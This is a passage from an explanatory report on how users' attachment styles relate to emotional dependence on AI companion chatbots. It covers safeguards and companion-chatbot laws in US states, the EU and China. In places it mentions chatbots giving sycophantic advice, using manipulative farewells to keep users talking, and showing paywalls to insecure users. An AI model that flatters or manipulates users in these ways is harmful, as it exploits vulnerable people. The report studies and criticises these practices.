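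It is less clear how much attachment adds once the other predictors are known. Wang and colleagues found that the two attachment scores explained 13.5% of the variation in emotional engagement with ChatGPT beyond what age, gender and frequency of use explained. That is a useful amount, but their model did not include loneliness or seeing AI as human, and the result concerns emotional engagement rather than harm.

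The figures from Liu and colleagues suggest a much smaller gain for dependence. Loneliness and attachment anxiety each correlated about .21 with dependence and .62 with each other. Loneliness alone therefore explains 0.21², or 4.4%, of the variation in dependence. Together they explain:

2 × 0.21² × (1 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62²) ≈ 5.4%

Adding attachment anxiety gains only one percentage point, because the two scores overlap so much.

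Direct signs of trouble should predict harm much better than an attachment score does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the users who come to harm and 5% of the others say they have tried and failed to cut back. In the group of 1,000, that would be about 25 harmed users and 48 unharmed ones, so a user who says this would have about a 34% risk of harm, compared with 10% for a user with a preoccupied score.

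An attachment score becomes more useful after such a sign has appeared, and a therapist could reasonably ask about attachment then. If the sign is equally informative for everyone, the risk is about 53% for preoccupied users who mention failed attempts and 28% for others who do. The real gap is probably smaller, because preoccupied people may be quicker to tell a chatbot about their struggles whether or not they have come to harm.

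### Reading attachment from chat text

Few users will fill in an attachment questionnaire before chatting, so a company that wanted to adapt its chatbot to each user's attachment pattern would probably have to infer that pattern from what the user types. Wang and colleagues think chatbots may eventually be able to do this in real time. They cite research in which language models inferred psychological characteristics from short texts more accurately than human judges did.

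In Wang and colleagues' study of 105 people, the use of emotional words correlated .31 with attachment anxiety (p = .001). The low p-value means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the link, but it doesn't mean that emotional words are a good predictor of any one person's anxiety. If scores are normally distributed, guessing that users with above-average emotional language are also above average on attachment anxiety, and that the rest are below average, would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wang and colleagues call these findings group-level associations, not individual-level inferences.

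Each person's language score was also an average over months of messages. One week of chat would be a worse guide to attachment, since a secure person going through a divorce will use many emotional words. Because avoidance had no reliable link with language, these measures could not distinguish preoccupied users from fearful ones, or secure users from dismissing ones.

A much better detector would still predict harm poorly. Suppose software correctly classified 80% of preoccupied users and 80% of everyone else. Among the 1,000 users, it would flag 160 preoccupied people and, by mistake, 160 others. After a company had profiled the personalities of all 1,000, about 7% of the flagged users would come to harm, compared with 4% of the rest.

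The main objection to such profiling is that a company could use it to exploit insecure users. Wang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that shows a paywall when it detects that someone needs reassurance. Exploiting users this way would require less accuracy than protecting them. If flagged users are even slightly more likely to pay, the company makes money on average, and it loses little by showing the paywall to someone who was feeling fine. A mistaken safeguard interrupts a person who had no problem and may drive them away.

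Users can't easily protect themselves against this. They can delete their names and addresses from a message, but the way they write about any subject still gives clues to their attachment pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators either ban the commercial use of such profiles or require companies to disclose them, for example on a page where users can see and correct their classification. Correction would be very important because half of the people flagged as preoccupied in the example above are not.

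Ciriello and colleagues want safeguards that take account of attachment style, but would forbid companies from using intimate behavioural data for advertising or upselling. These aims are hard to combine because the company would already hold a profile of the user, and a regulator would have to check what the company does with it. Letting users choose their own settings would make the profile unnecessary, though people who don't see their reliance as a problem may never change the settings.

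### Safeguards that suit one pattern and not another

Honest disagreement has the best evidence, from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophantic advice. But a user with fearful attachment may take it as rejection, so the chatbot would need to acknowledge the user's feelings before questioning their conclusion.

Limits on long sessions may miss the behaviour that worries researchers most. Ciriello and colleagues propose making long sessions harder to continue and checking regularly on the user's well-being. But a preoccupied user who asks the same question ten times in an evening, for two minutes each time, never has a long session. A short delay before answering a repeated question would suit her better. The delay should be predictable, because a chatbot that is only sometimes available, for reasons she can't see, would resemble the inconsistent care that is thought to teach people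 to cling.

Prompts towards human contact could have quite different effects on different people. Imagine that a chatbot asks, "Have you told a friend about this?"

- A secure user might realize that they haven't, and ring someone.
- A preoccupied user might already have told three friends, and now tell a fourth.
- A fearful user might take the question as a sign that the chatbot has had enough of them.
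- A dismissing user would probably ignore it.

An offer to help write a message to a specific person would be less likely to make a fearful user feel dismissed. The user could decide later whether to send it.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot set boundaries when a conversation turns from practical to emotional. A preoccupied or fearful user who went from asking about a spreadsheet to talking about her marriage would find the chatbot becoming more distant just as she began to confide in it. But they also recommend that the chatbot keep validating her feelings while encouraging her to talk to people, which might soften the effect.

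Researchers disagree more fundamentally about which users need support for self-reliance. Wang and colleagues would steer anxious users towards human relationships and help avoidant users do more on their own by giving them explanations and sources they can check instead of finished answers. Arriaga and colleagues' model implies nearly the opposite advice, that anxious people should build self-confidence and avoidant people should learn to depend on others.

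The two proposals have different aims. A dismissing user would probably prefer a chatbot that teaches him to manage alone, and he might rely on it less for his work, but it would also confirm his belief that he doesn't need anyone. If the goal is to make people more secure, it is the preoccupied user who should practise handling things herself. Another of Wang and colleagues' ideas, borrowed from Emotionally Focused Therapy (a treatment based on attachment theory), would suit her well. The chatbot would guide her through a brief calming exercise before continuing an emotionally charged conversation.

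Researchers have tested some parts of these safeguards, but no study in the table compared their effects across the four attachment patterns.

| Safeguard | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic advice. | Whether people who get honest advice depend on the chatbot less over time |
| Limits on long sessions | Kirk and colleagues gave everyone one short session a day. | Whether people with unlimited access would have done worse |
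| Prompts towards human contact | Students who texted a fellow student became less lonely. | Whether a chatbot's reminder would get anyone to do this |
| Support for self-reliance | New parents who felt more confident were slightly less anxious about their relationship six months later. | Whether a chatbot can build that kind of confidence |
| A less humanlike voice | Fang and colleagues compared a neutral voice with an expressive one and report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. | Whether a plainer voice matters to people who already love their companion |

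Ciriello and colleagues suggest giving secure users the plainer voice and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, so that it doesn't displace their human relationships. Reminders may do little for people who are already attached, such as the Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting a chatbot they knew was software.

### Rules that depend on age

Lawmakers have mostly used age to decide who needs protection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), one of the first laws on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law does not address emotional dependence as such. It does not require any reminder for a preoccupied adult who talks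 to a companion all night, unless a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

Many other states have followed. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures this year. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 state laws passed by September, nine of which take effect in 2027. Ten give minors extra protection, generally including reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require providers to do more for users of any age who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Those users are vulnerable, but a crisis is a much later and more serious sign than dependence.

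California and New York have since gone further for minors. On 10 September, California's governor signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat a dependent adult, since the time limits don't apply to adults.

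New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes as more far-reaching. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the law restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18, including simulating emotions, flattering the user and using something a child confided the day before.

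The European Commission proposed a similar approach in September. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the EU KIDS Act would bar chatbots accessible to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, it would also bar them from reusing what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh points out that memory can protect a child as well as bind them to the chatbot, since a system that has no record of a child's suicidal thoughts last night may miss the danger today. Reactions to the lack of memory might also vary by attachment pattern, with someone who fears exposure feeling relieved and someone who fears being unimportant feeling hurt.

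Rules about design have an advantage over rules that require companies to identify vulnerable people. A regulator needs to know only a feature's average effect on users to ban it, and experiments can measure that without identifying which children have a preoccupied attachment style. But Roeingh notes that dependence can grow out of months of harmless-looking conversations, so a provider may struggle to predict it before release.

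### China's rule for users who seem dependent

China has come closest to treating adults differently according to how dependent they are. Its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid companies to cater excessively to users of any age in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Companies also may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and must give elderly users extra guidance.

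The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a reminder about the time for every user after each two hours of continuous use. It requires pop-ups saying that the replies come from an AI only for users who seem overly dependent or addicted. Latham & Watkins' summary, however, lists both reminders as duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence.

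The pop-up depends on a user's behaviour, not their personality, which the worked example suggests is the better basis. It may not help much, but it is a minor enough intervention that false alarms hardly matter. The same rules require companies to let users leave promptly and forbid them from prolonging the conversation to stop users leaving. This would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, without anyone having to judge who is vulnerable.

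In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that China's rules identify vulnerable groups by too narrow a criterion, and propose considering mental state as well. This could cover adults whom age limits miss. But companies would have to assess users' mental state, which would give them information that makes users easier to exploit.

None of these laws appears to sort adults by attachment pattern. New York's may still affect adults indirectly. According to Brinsa, every user gets the child's version of a chatbot until they prove they are an adult, so many adults might talk to a less flattering companion by default. But the users who most want flattery would have the strongest reason to prove their age.
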